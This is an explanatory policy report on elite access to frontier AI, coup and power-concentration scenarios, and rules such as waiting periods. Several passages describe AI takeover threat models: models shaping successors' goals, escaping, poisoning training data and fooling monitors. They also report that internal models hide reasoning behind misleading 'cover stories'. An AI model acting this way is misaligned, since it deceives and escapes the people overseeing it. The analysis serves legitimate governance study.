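4. She has the army's autonomous weapons put her orders first. She needs the weapons, and generals and suppliers who accept the rule. Any of them could object. The public might see the weapons on parade without knowing whom they obeyed.
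5. She ignores a lost election. She needs enough obedient force and a public that thinks resistance is hopeless. Soldiers, police and protesters could refuse, in full view of the world.

She might never need the last step, because she could stay in office without an obvious coup if selective prosecutions and skilled propaganda won her every election. According to *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), this kind of consolidation is probably more plausible than a coup. In an interview with Qureshi, Hadshar similarly doubted that checks and balances built for human speeds would keep working at AI speeds.

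The president's first and fourth steps depend on a supplier's consent, which was also at issue in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call that dispute a warning shot. A head of government can punish a supplier for refusing or turn to a more willing company, so a refusal gives the public a warning and some time but may not stop the plan.

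### How big a lead would they need?

Both scenarios require AI well ahead of everyone else's. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that companies, states and branches of government can check each other only while none of them can vastly out-think the rest.

Forethought cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress at recent rates. In that case, a company four months ahead would have an advantage like ChatGPT's over GPT-2. On Anthropic's capability index, three years of progress at the pace before October 2025 is about 45 points, nine times the average gap of 5 points between Anthropic's internal and public models.

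The estimate is one researcher's judgement, and by his own figures slower progress is more likely. It also starts from full automation, which no company had announced by December 2026. Still, it shows that today's small leads could grow.

A smaller lead might be enough in a single field. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. But AI can also help defenders, and countries could become more stable if an advance helps defenders more than it helps attackers.

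### Can a handful of people control a country?

Small groups have seized power before. Forethought gives three examples from the political scientist Erica De Bruin. In the 1960s, 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon, and 60 overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin. Only 10 carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

These soldiers succeeded because other forces did not oppose them. In Gabon, however, French troops soon intervened and restored the president. None of the three countries was a mature democracy, and 80,000 Hours notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. The examples show that a very small force can take power, but only when no stronger force opposes it.

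AI might help plotters get military units to comply. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* draws on research finding that visible signs of control influence whether units do so. Plotters with much better hacking tools could break into military communications and make a failing coup look certain to succeed. If many officers relied on the same AI adviser, whoever controlled it could have it advise them all to cooperate.

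Keeping control of the country would be harder than seizing it. The new rulers would still need people to run power stations, ports and hospitals, at least until robots could do that work. Plotters who took over the government would not control everything, and 80,000 Hours accepts that a group that had taken over one institution might still be far from making all the important decisions about the future.

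*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post written soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, argues that the danger is already closer because such a model could let fewer people with less expertise disrupt important computer systems at a decisive moment. This is plausible for an attack on a power grid or an election database. But the post goes too far when it says that Mythos makes hacking robot armies feel like a near-term threat. An army would first have to replace many of its soldiers with autonomous weapons, which a hacking model can't bring about.

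### Would rival companies stop them?

A rival with an equally good model could look for hidden loyalties, repair the systems that plotters meant to attack, and warn the public. Forethought gives several reasons why rivals might keep up. The computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by two-thirds each year, people may steal models, and rising profits may attract new developers. In one dataset of the most expensive models, the number of groups developing them rose from four in the two decades before 2020 to more than twenty afterwards. Forethought considers the reasons to expect fewer companies stronger, but by December 2026 the public evidence better fitted the view that rivals would keep up. Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly level, and open-weight models were a few months behind.

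Competition between companies makes it harder for one of them to dominate, but it gives less protection against a head of government, who can put pressure on all of them or merge them. It also spreads dangerous abilities to more people who might misuse them, such as a small group planning sabotage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, because the outcome depends on who can hold users to account and challenge their decisions.

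### Staff, courts and refusals

Employees are probably the strongest check at present. AI companies still need people to direct their AI agents, and these people can resign, refuse or talk to journalists. In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to journalists. But this check weakens as AI does more of the work, because a chief executive who needed five loyal engineers instead of five hundred could keep a secret much more easily. Staff may also be reluctant to act because they hold shares in the company or believe it is protecting the world from a worse competitor.

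Courts can act fast when someone brings them a clear case, but they are much slower against a company that grows powerful by legal means. Forethought notes that complex antitrust cases often take years, and that American law permits a monopoly that doesn't compete unfairly. A chief executive could also spread assets among subsidiaries and allies to hide their extent. Even a quick ruling works only if people obey it, so a president who had already replaced her officials and soldiers would have little to fear from a judge.

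Developers could also train models to refuse to help with a coup. This would stop crude requests, but much of the work would look innocent. A model can't easily infer what a user will do with a lobbying plan or a flaw it finds in a ministry's software, particularly if the user divides the work among many conversations. Company leaders might also use a version without refusals. Forethought cites OpenAI's description of research models that the company trains to be helpful even when the answers are unsafe.

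AI refusals could still prevent some attempts. Many people might seize power only if it were easy, and a leader who had to ask engineers to remove a model's rule against coups would alert them to the plan. But this protection, too, depends on having engineers who can refuse the request.

Plotters would also have to trust their own AI. In a LessWrong discussion of Forethought's report, *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, since the plotters couldn't easily use people to control it. This risk gives sensible people a strong reason not to try. It is less likely to deter someone reckless, and everyone else would be no better off if the AI took power instead.

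### Who would the elite be?

The people with better access to AI don't form one group with one interest, and most of them couldn't carry out either scenario.

Executives at AI companies can decide how to train a model, who may use it, how much computing power each user gets and what records the company keeps. This gives them far more control than someone who only uses the model. But they have no army or police, they answer to boards and investors, and they compete with rival companies.

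Ordinary staff may use the same model without any of that authority. An engineer probably couldn't secretly retrain it while colleagues were checking her work. Staff also have the most to lose from the automation that would let executives act alone, so they are more useful as a check on the elite than as members of it.

Officials have legal powers and armed force that no company can match, but those powers are divided among them. An analyst testing a model can't order troops, a general can't set the budget, and a legislator may have no access to the best models. Only a head of government, perhaps with a few military and security chiefs, could combine enough of these powers to attempt the second scenario. Even they might rely on a company that could change or withdraw the AI.

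Large customers have the least control. A bank with early access to Mythos can't inspect the model's training or stop Anthropic from ending its access. It would also have good reason to fear a coup, because the new rulers could seize its property. A cloud company that hosts a developer's models is in a stronger position because it owns the computers and could switch them off. It would have that power even if its own staff never used the models.

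The most dangerous group would probably be an alliance between a head of government and the executives of a leading AI company, because each has what the other lacks. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* predicts that plotters will pressure, recruit or infiltrate whichever organisation controls the best AI. The alliance would exclude most officials, most of the company's staff and nearly all of the company's customers. Those excluded would have a motive to stop it, and they would have the means as long as the plotters still needed them.

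## Is it safer to withhold the strongest models from the public?

Withholding a strong model for a few months probably makes serious misuse less likely, especially if defenders use the time to repair their software. The case for withholding it is much weaker when the company keeps using the model to build better ones. The public is then safer from misuse by strangers, but more exposed to faults in the model that outsiders can't see and to whoever controls it.

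### The defenders' head start

The reasoning behind Project Glasswing is that if attackers and defenders got a model like Mythos Preview on the same day, the attackers would be ready first. Attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered software flaws, according to Just Security, and experts normally need a lot of time to write an exploit. Mythos Preview could write one within minutes or hours, while organisations often take weeks or months to install a patch that already exists.

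Giving defenders the model early gives them time to repair flaws before attackers can use it. Suppose a maintainer needs four weeks to repair a flaw, and every four weeks after that, half of the users who still lack the repair install it. If attackers get the model nine weeks after the maintainer, 42% of users are still exposed. If they get it after 26 weeks, only 2% are.

The repair times are invented, but the two delays are realistic. Fable 5 launched nine weeks after Glasswing was announced, and open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity by about 26 weeks. The head start is worth much more if the public version's safeguards hold, because attackers then have to wait for an open model.

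The calculation leaves out flaws that nobody repairs, and maintainers have not yet fixed most of the flaws Anthropic has reported to them. A longer delay would protect users of the unrepaired software only if someone repaired it.

Withholding a model also keeps it away from many potential attackers. A developer can check the staff of 50 companies, but it can't tell in advance which few of its hundreds of millions of users want to hack a hospital.

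The other main argument is that nobody can recall a capability once it has spread. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable in June, but it can't take back the exploits that users have already written or the skills that a competitor's model has learned from the withdrawn model's answers. A developer that waits too long can still correct that later, but it may be unable to undo a mistaken release. This is a good reason to delay a release when the developer expects to learn something soon, but not to withhold the model forever.

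The argument for withholding the strongest models gained force in early December 2026, when eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, joined the US government in urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz (2026) warns in *AI #197* that AI will break things in ways people had not considered, and that some of the consequences could be terrifying if closed American models did not have a large lead. A lead of several months would give defenders a chance to replace weak encryption before a hostile government's model found the same weakness.

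### How much time does withholding buy?

AI-assisted attacks rose sharply in the autumn of 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) links many of those breaches to AI.

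The rise supports the fear that attacks increase when more people have capable AI. It is weaker evidence for withholding the best models, because the attackers the British agency described used cheap open models or illicitly resold access. Keeping the newest model inside a company would not have stopped them. The agency also found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. It said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks it had seen.

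Attackers do not exploit every flaw that AI finds. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) cites VulnCheck's finding that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. That is lower than Just Security's historical figure, so the two probably count differently. But the number of recorded flaws more than doubled in 2026, so at a steady share, attackers exploited about twice as many.

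Just Security supports Glasswing but says that restricting release "only buys time". Other American companies were likely to develop similar abilities, and Chinese developers had repeatedly matched American frontier models within months, partly through distillation. Restricting access to Mythos might slow them but would not stop them. At least one group also got into Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors.

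Some critics doubt that danger was the main reason for holding models back. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, sees a repeat of GPT-2, which OpenAI said in 2019 was too dangerous to release. Several people credited on that announcement, including Dario Amodei, later went to Anthropic. In Marcus's account, Anthropic frightened the media about Mythos, added some guardrails and then sold it to anyone who could pay.

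Marcus's suspicion is reasonable, because a warning that a product is too powerful also advertises it. But his comparison with GPT-2 is imperfect. Outside tests found that Mythos Preview was well ahead at exploiting flaws, while people rated text from the full GPT-2 only slightly more credible than text from the next largest version. Anthropic had also said from the start that it hoped to release models of this class once it had better safeguards. Releasing Fable with safeguards fits that plan as well as it fits Marcus's account.

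### Why delaying only the release could backfire

In the summer of 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI might develop, published the fullest argument against this kind of delay. *Beware delaying public deployment* recommends that companies delay public release only if they also slow down development and internal use. It begins with a simplified account of how an AI takeover could happen:

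1. A company uses a new model internally. The model does AI research and helps to build a stronger one.
2. The company releases the stronger model. If that model has both the goal of taking over and the ability to do so, it takes over. If not, it starts work on its own successor, and the cycle repeats.

Testing a model just before its release is too late, even if the disaster happens afterwards, because an earlier model has already shaped the new one's goals. In the group's scenario *AI 2027*, a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5, whose goals conflict with people's. By December of that year, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030.

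The same reasoning applies to a model secretly loyal to a few executives, because a test just before release would again come too late.

According to the post, a company would probably fail to keep such a model locked away indefinitely. The model could appear safe in tests, or outmanoeuvre the people who wanted to hold it back. Competition would create pressure to release something so useful. The model might also escape, or someone might steal it.

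Delaying release does harm even if nothing goes wrong inside the company, because people can't prepare for abilities they haven't seen. In *AI 2027*, only the leading company and a few senior officials see how fast AI is improving, which contributes to the lack of effective action. Outsiders also can't use the best models for safety research, settling disputes, or working out what is true. A program like Glasswing restores some of these benefits, but the post's author guesses that it misses most of them.

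Rules can cause such delays by accident. The post cites the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, which set requirements that developers must meet before releasing a model. Those requirements may be worthwhile, but they can also lengthen the period when only the company can use the model.

The author makes two large concessions. The first is that delaying the earliest models that people could misuse to cause a catastrophe would probably reduce the risk in the short term. Over about one to five years the effect is less clear, because gradual releases help people understand the danger and let more defenders prepare. The author thinks delay is probably harmful in the longer term. By then the worst threats may come from technologies that nobody has invented yet, and coping with them may depend more on how well society has adapted to AI than on any particular defence.

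The post describes a version of withholding that might work well against misuse. Developers would release only models that gave attackers nothing new, so defenders would always be well ahead. But the economic cost would be high, and everyone would have to keep to the policy for years. If the public suddenly got a much stronger model after a long delay, society could be less prepared than if the improvements had come gradually.

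The author also concedes that public release speeds up rivals' AI research, which is "plausibly the biggest downside". This speeds up overall progress and leaves the leader less time to be careful. Safeguards that block frontier AI research could reduce the problem, and the author tentatively considers the remaining downside worth accepting.

The post is least convincing on Mythos itself. It tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released the model soon after training it, because it did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. But attacks can do great harm without causing a global catastrophe. Anthropic still doubted in June that its safeguards were good enough, and an immediate release would have given defenders no head start. The argument about successors applies better to a model that can do most AI research by itself, which Mythos could not.

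### Patel's rule: release first, then build

On December 2, 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel proposed a specific rule to address this worry. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) takes up Amodei's proposal for a waiting period before a company may use a new model to develop a better one. Patel would let the company use the model to build a successor only after releasing it and letting the public use it for at least 90 days.

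Similar ideas had appeared before. In a footnote to its post, the AI Futures Project favoured releasing models to the public before using them for internal research, at least once models could nearly automate that research. A week before Patel's essay, Brinton had proposed that companies use only publicly released models for their own research. He argued that this would protect the companies' revenue and let the United States keep its lead over China, though he didn't think it would slow AI enough by itself.

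Patel's rule would not require a company to release every model it trains. The company could take time to make a model honest and helpful, and to build safeguards against biological weapons and cyberattacks. The public version could also refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to overtake an American company during the 90 days. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research only if Fable was available to the public.

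If the rule had applied in 2026, Anthropic could not have used Mythos to build its successor until September 7, because Fable came out on June 9. That is more than six months after Anthropic's staff got Mythos. In practice, the rule would have given Anthropic a strong reason to finish the safeguards and release Fable sooner.

Patel thinks that without such a rule, companies will have less and less reason to release their best models. Release takes a lot of work that does nothing for AI research. A company has to build filters and interfaces, secure the model on its partners' clouds, and deal with lawyers and publicity. It also has to train the model for tasks its researchers don't need, such as designing slides. In a race to build superintelligence, this effort slows the company down.

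Releases could also become unpopular. Patel says AI has not yet automated any white-collar jobs from end to end, but he expects it to start automating some within a year or two. If every new model threatened another group of workers, the companies might fear a public or government reaction, which they could avoid by using the model only internally.

Revenue from customers would matter less to a company that expected to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, quotes the figures Patel uses to support this point, which come from a leaked letter to investors in the Situational Awareness fund. According to the letter, about a third of all Claude usage is Anthropic's own, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year, and an estimated 70% or more of Anthropic's computing goes to training, experiments and the company's own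 use of Claude.

Those figures show how much computing Anthropic devotes to its own work, but not that it is about to stop serving customers. It still needs their money to pay for chips, and it now has public shareholders. Competition was also still leading companies to release models frequently in the autumn of 2026. Patel's prediction is more plausible for a company far ahead of its competitors, because customers would have no comparable model to switch to.

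### Does "too risky for the public" mean "too risky for research"?

Patel's main argument is that a company that can't trust a model with the public certainly can't trust it to build the next model. He compares using such a model internally to deciding that a dog is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with a baby. In his view, a model that helps build its successor could poison the training data and leave hidden weaknesses in the systems meant to contain later models. The successor could then do everything the present model can do and more.

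Whether it is safer to withhold a model depends on the model. Public release exposes a model to hostile users, while internal use exposes the company to the model's own faults. A model that does whatever its user asks would be dangerous in public because some users would ask for a biological weapon, but it might be safe for trusted researchers who want help with an experiment. A model with a hidden aim of sabotaging AI research might be dangerous to those researchers, yet answer millions of people's questions about cooking and tax without any trouble.

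Public release also exposes a model to more attempts at misuse. A filter that misses one dangerous request in 10,000 lets through 100 if hostile users make a million attempts. A company with a few thousand vetted staff might never face a hostile request. It can also log all their work, limit what the model can access and tolerate false alarms that would drive customers away.

Patel replies that making a model safe for the public requires only steps the company must take anyway before trusting the model to work on its successor. If monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a weapon, he argues, they can't be relied on to catch rogue agents in a data centre. Even if staff make no hostile requests, a model with bad goals could make a million attempts of its own, and it might understand the monitors better than any outsider does.

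The safeguards a company needs for public release only partly overlap with those it needs for internal use. Some public safeguards exist only because the developer doesn't know its users. A filter that recognises questions about dangerous viruses may also have nothing in common with a system that checks changes to training code, so one can fail while the other works. But both settings require a company to know what its model is doing and to stop it in time, so a company's failure to do this in public suggests that it may also fail internally.

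So whether Patel's conclusion follows depends on why the company is holding the model back. It follows if testers found that the model deceives its monitors, but not if they found that clever users could get instructions for a weapon from an otherwise reliable model. The insiders who spoke to Mills said that some of the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning entirely or write a misleading "cover story" for the people checking it. Mills also reports that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

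Ninety days of public use without incident would not prove that a model was fit to build its successor. AdamYedidia, who otherwise found Patel's essay very convincing, doubts its argument on this point. Most users never give a model a chance to tamper with another model's training, and a capable model might behave well until it had that chance. Patel's exception makes the problem worse, because if the public version refuses to do frontier AI research, the public can't find out how the model behaves when it does that work.

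The trial would still reveal faults that also matter in research, because millions of people would notice if a model often cheated on programming tasks or lied about its work. Outsiders would also learn roughly how capable the next generation of research tools was, which they can't do when a company keeps the model to itself.

Patel's rule addresses only part of the problem of privileged access. It restricts the use of a model to build its successor, but a company could still use an unreleased model to plan its lobbying, search for flaws in other people's software or trade shares. To prevent that, a rule would have to cover every kind of internal use.

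### Three policies for one model

Suppose a company has trained a model that can write exploits, speed up AI research and design drugs. The table compares three policies the company could adopt for the model. Under the second policy, the company's own staff count as vetted users.

| Policy | Who gains | Which risk grows |
|---|---|---|
| Release to all, with safeguards | Ordinary users, small firms, outside researchers and rival developers | Misuse by people who get around the safeguards, and faster AI research by rivals |
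| Release to vetted users | Staff, selected customers and governments, and people whose software they repair | Concentration of power, and hidden faults passed on to the next model |
| No use by anyone, except for safety tests | People whom the model could have harmed, and rivals who keep going | A less careful developer reaches the same ability first, while patients wait for drugs |

Releasing a model to everyone narrows the access gap the most, but some of its capabilities are more dangerous than others. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that attackers probably have a bigger advantage over defenders in biology than in hacking, but that refusals work better in biology because they hinder defenders less. The company could therefore block dangerous biology requests from nearly everyone with little loss. Blocking requests for exploits would do more harm, because professional security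 testers need them too. The company also has to assume that some users will get around whatever safeguards it chooses.

Just Security considers limiting access to vetted users uniquely effective for cyber risks, because defenders can fix the flaws that the model finds, and people outside the program benefit when they install the fixes. But those people still depend on someone else's choices. In the spring, for example, the US administration reportedly resisted Anthropic's plan to add 70 organisations to Glasswing. Just Security also expects excluded Chinese companies to try harder to catch up, though their exclusion may give China more reason to negotiate.

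The same policy is much harder to justify for the model's research skills. Each month of private use could help the company build something stronger, and the customers vetted for security work could not check how. A company could give defenders early access to the model's hacking skills while barring its own researchers from using the model to build a successor. Defenders would keep their head start, and the company would lose one of its main reasons to prolong the delay.

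If a company bars everyone, including its own staff, from using a model, no one has privileged access. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a temporary version of this ban. A company would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model, then use the model only for safety tests for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one named version early, for instance to counter a model already causing damage. But the proposal doesn't require the company to release the model afterwards, so staff could still have it to themselves once the period ended.

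Even a model that nobody uses isn't completely safe. Someone could steal it, and the AI Futures Project warns that a sufficiently dangerous model might escape or persuade people to deploy it. Not training such a model would be safer.

A 90-day wait might fit within the American lead over China, but a ban of several years would not. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Amodei rejects a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that developers can build it safely. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so probably needs an international agreement. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would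 have the United States resume development, but only as fast as it needed to avoid losing.

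## Which rules could narrow the access gap or limit its use?

Laws in California, New York and the EU require AI companies to report on some of the models they use internally. They don't limit how long a company may keep a model to itself, specify who else should get access, or stop insiders from using it to gain power. Rules that would do these things are still mostly proposals, and each would weaken a different part of the objection that AI augmentation empowers an elite.

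| What the rule changes | Examples | Premise it weakens | Who might enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows about internal models | Regular reports, outside evaluators | Others can't check the advantage | State regulators, the EU's AI Office |
| How long a company may use a model alone | Waiting periods, power to block training | The advantage grows | A national agency |
| Who else gets access | Published criteria, appeals, equal terms | Some groups have much better access, which gives them an advantage over others | Competition authorities, an independent body |
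| What insiders may do | Logs, joint approval, personal liability | The advantage can become control | Outside auditors, courts |

### What companies must already report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, explicitly cover internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares them with the EU's rules and a federal bill, as all four stood in January 2026.

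Under both state laws, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must review its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses one "extensively internally". Every quarter, it must send regulators a confidential summary of its assessments of internal use. But it must publish a report on a particular model only when it makes that model available to outsiders.

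Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Unlike California, New York makes developers register every two years, but it lacks California's protections for some employees who report concerns.

The EU's AI Act covers internal models less directly. It applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its "own use", which Kwon and Casper think includes most internal deployment. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but in their view a company can't use that exemption for a model that speeds up its commercial research. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice, which adds detail to the Act's rules, must assess risks throughout a model's life, but they owe regulators a detailed report only when they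 place the model on the market. A model can count as "on the market" once its developer builds it into a system for its own use, so a company and the AI Office could disagree about whether an internal model needs a detailed report.

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in these rules, the first of which is their scope. Neither state defines "extensively", so a company could claim that months of daily use by its researchers are still part of development. The federal bill, introduced in September 2025, would forbid companies from deploying models that break its rules, but it defines deployment as giving outsiders access, so the ban would not apply to a model used only inside the company.

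The second gap is that internal models change constantly, while companies decide which changes are big enough to report. A company might assess a model in January, then spend February training it on the company's own code and connecting it to new tools. By March the model could have very different abilities, even if the company judged each change too small to report.

Third, regulators know only what companies tell them. The two states receive summaries rather than test data and have no independent way to check the summaries. The federal bill would let officials demand a model's code, training data and parameters, but they would first have to know the model existed.

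Another weakness of the laws, with respect to the elite objection, is that the reports that states require on internal use concern catastrophic risk. A company could comply fully without disclosing that its managers were using a private model to plan their lobbying.

### What better reports would contain

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose fuller reports in four categories:

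- Capabilities, such as how far internal models differ from public ones in fields like hacking, and what share of the company's internal computing they use.
- Usage, such as how long models work without human steering, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- Safety mitigations, such as how the company monitors its models and whether it has tested if they can fool the monitors.
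- Governance, such as which uses the company forbids, roughly how many employees have access and how senior they are.

A company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of the models changed significantly. It would publish a summary and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted auditors.

Regular figures on capabilities would let the public track the gap between internal and public models, which outsiders have had to estimate mostly from one company's chart. Charnock and colleagues list this comparison among their four highest-priority disclosures. The number and seniority of people with access matter more for concentration of power, but they are not among the four. The proposal also covers only models that help with AI research or run the company's technical systems, so it would miss a model used only for lobbying or trading.

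Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the reports would be hard to verify. One solution is to let outsiders test the models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of the risks. Regular assessments like this would make it harder for a company to understate its lead.

Disclosure can also do harm. If a company reports that it has moved much of its computing to internal research, its rivals may rush to do the same. Confidential reports avoid this problem, but they add regulators and auditors to the small group of people who know what is coming. The cost of reporting is unlikely to entrench large companies much, because most of it comes from setting up the first report and the state duties apply to large developers.

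### Amodei's five proposals

Reports tell outsiders about a private model but don't stop its developer from using it to pull further ahead. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed rules that would. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation, whose wording Lifland quotes at length:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally. They would publicly disclose serious incidents.
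2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use, but only through a well-defined procedure.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait.
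5. The government would pace the frontier. Amodei's preferred method is to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The tests and evaluators would help outsiders check what a company does in private. The wait is meant to slow the growth of the company's advantage by delaying when a better model can help build the next one.

At Anthropic's recent pace of 29 points a year on its capability index, 60 to 90 days of progress is about 5 to 7 points. The gap between its internal and public models averaged about 5 points. If Anthropic kept releasing models as quickly as before, the public would often have a model close to the new one by the time researchers could use the new one to help build a successor. But Amodei's rule would not require the company to release anything. Patel's version would add that requirement.

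### What Anthropic has done voluntarily

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days. Safety and security work is exempt, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Parekh also notes that Amodei calls the company's measures experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from developing capabilities to working on safety, and is moving more than 100 others.

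Anthropic has taken three other measures, each a different delay. It has postponed the first main stage of training for its next model from November until at least January, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It also delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

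Pausing release widens the access gap if staff keep using the models, while limiting internal use narrows it. Postponing training gives the public time to catch up only if the company keeps releasing the models it already has.

Anthropic has also given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture employee-like access. Amodei compares this to banking supervision, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself, especially when Amodei's own company is winning the race. In a newsletter about that article, Karpf adds that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by a company can report a problem, but can't fine the company or make it stop.

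### Would a waiting period buy enough time?

Lifland supports the risk assessments, audits and evaluators. He also likes the idea of a waiting period but wants a longer one. The table gives his estimates of how much a wait would delay two milestones, and an estimate for superintelligence from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
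|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90-day wait) |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months (60–90-day wait) |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60-day wait) |

All three rows come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two".

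Lifland estimates that postponing training by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Both can be right, because a company can lose much of its lead through a delay that barely slows the research that leads to dangerous models.

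Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, suggests that the slowdown Amodei offers is too small. He compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and in his view Amodei is offering to slow down to 85.

How far a wait would narrow the access gap depends on which companies and models it covers. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so the wait is less likely than most regulation to entrench the leaders. But it would cover only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might avoid it by giving its researchers a series of slightly better models. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait assume that it covers every small improvement, an assumption he describes as generous.

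### Who would enforce the new rules?

Amodei suggests that Congress could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is needed. In a second newsletter, Parekh writes that the power to block training is close to requiring a licence to train. He contrasts it with an essay that OpenAI's leaders published the same day, which calls for shared limits on superintelligence but doesn't specify a government role or a means of enforcement.

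A licence could entrench incumbents, because large companies can afford the lawyers and testing that a regulator expects. It could also strengthen another part of the elite, the government officials who decide which models to block. Lifland expects disputes over those decisions, since nobody can yet measure the risks well, though he still prefers the government's judgement to the companies'. A government could use this discretion to spare a friendly company and stop one that criticises it. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes that risk easy to imagine, so the "well-defined" procedure in Amodei's proposal is essential. Companies should be able to see the tests in advance and challenge a decision in court.

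Lifland would rather cap the computing that companies use for AI research. An agency could measure that computing more easily than it could judge whether a model was safe enough. But a cap that applied equally to everyone might keep the current leaders ahead, and companies could try to disguise research as ordinary business use.

Mowshowitz's more basic objection, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), is that Amodei merely asserts that careful work can make the risks very small. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's example will start a "race to the top" on safety, but Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and points out that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to build superintelligence itself. But he agrees with Amodei that federal law should set a minimum, leaving states free to go further, and that companies should remain liable for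 harm even if they obey the rules.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but any bill will still need the president's signature. Supporters also have to decide what they want a bill to do. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that no one knows what "pacing" would mean in practice and that policymakers may choose a flawed version if nobody develops a better one first.

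### Fairer ways to choose who gets access

Publishing the criteria for early access is the easiest change, since Anthropic already does so for its cyber program. Published criteria help qualified applicants who lack connections, but they can still exclude newcomers. For example, Anthropic requires small testing firms to have a registration at least a year old, which shuts out new firms. The rule would have the same effect if a regulator set it.

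Appeals would help applicants whom a company had turned down unfairly. They could take their complaints to an independent panel instead of applying again to the same company. The panel would have to work fast, because when the public is only about two months behind, a panel that takes three months may grant access to a model that no longer gives anyone an advantage. Developers would also object to serving a customer they distrusted, because they could be blamed if that customer misused the model.

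A rule of equal terms would go further. If a developer gave one security company early access, it would have to offer competitors that met the same criteria the same model on the same date and at the same price. Early access would then give the company less of an advantage, because those competitors could use the same model.

Railways and telephone companies have long had similar duties to serve customers fairly, and competition authorities could enforce this one. They would have to decide which applicants were alike and watch for hidden favours such as extra computing power. A developer might respond by giving no outsiders early access, which would leave its own staff with a larger advantage.

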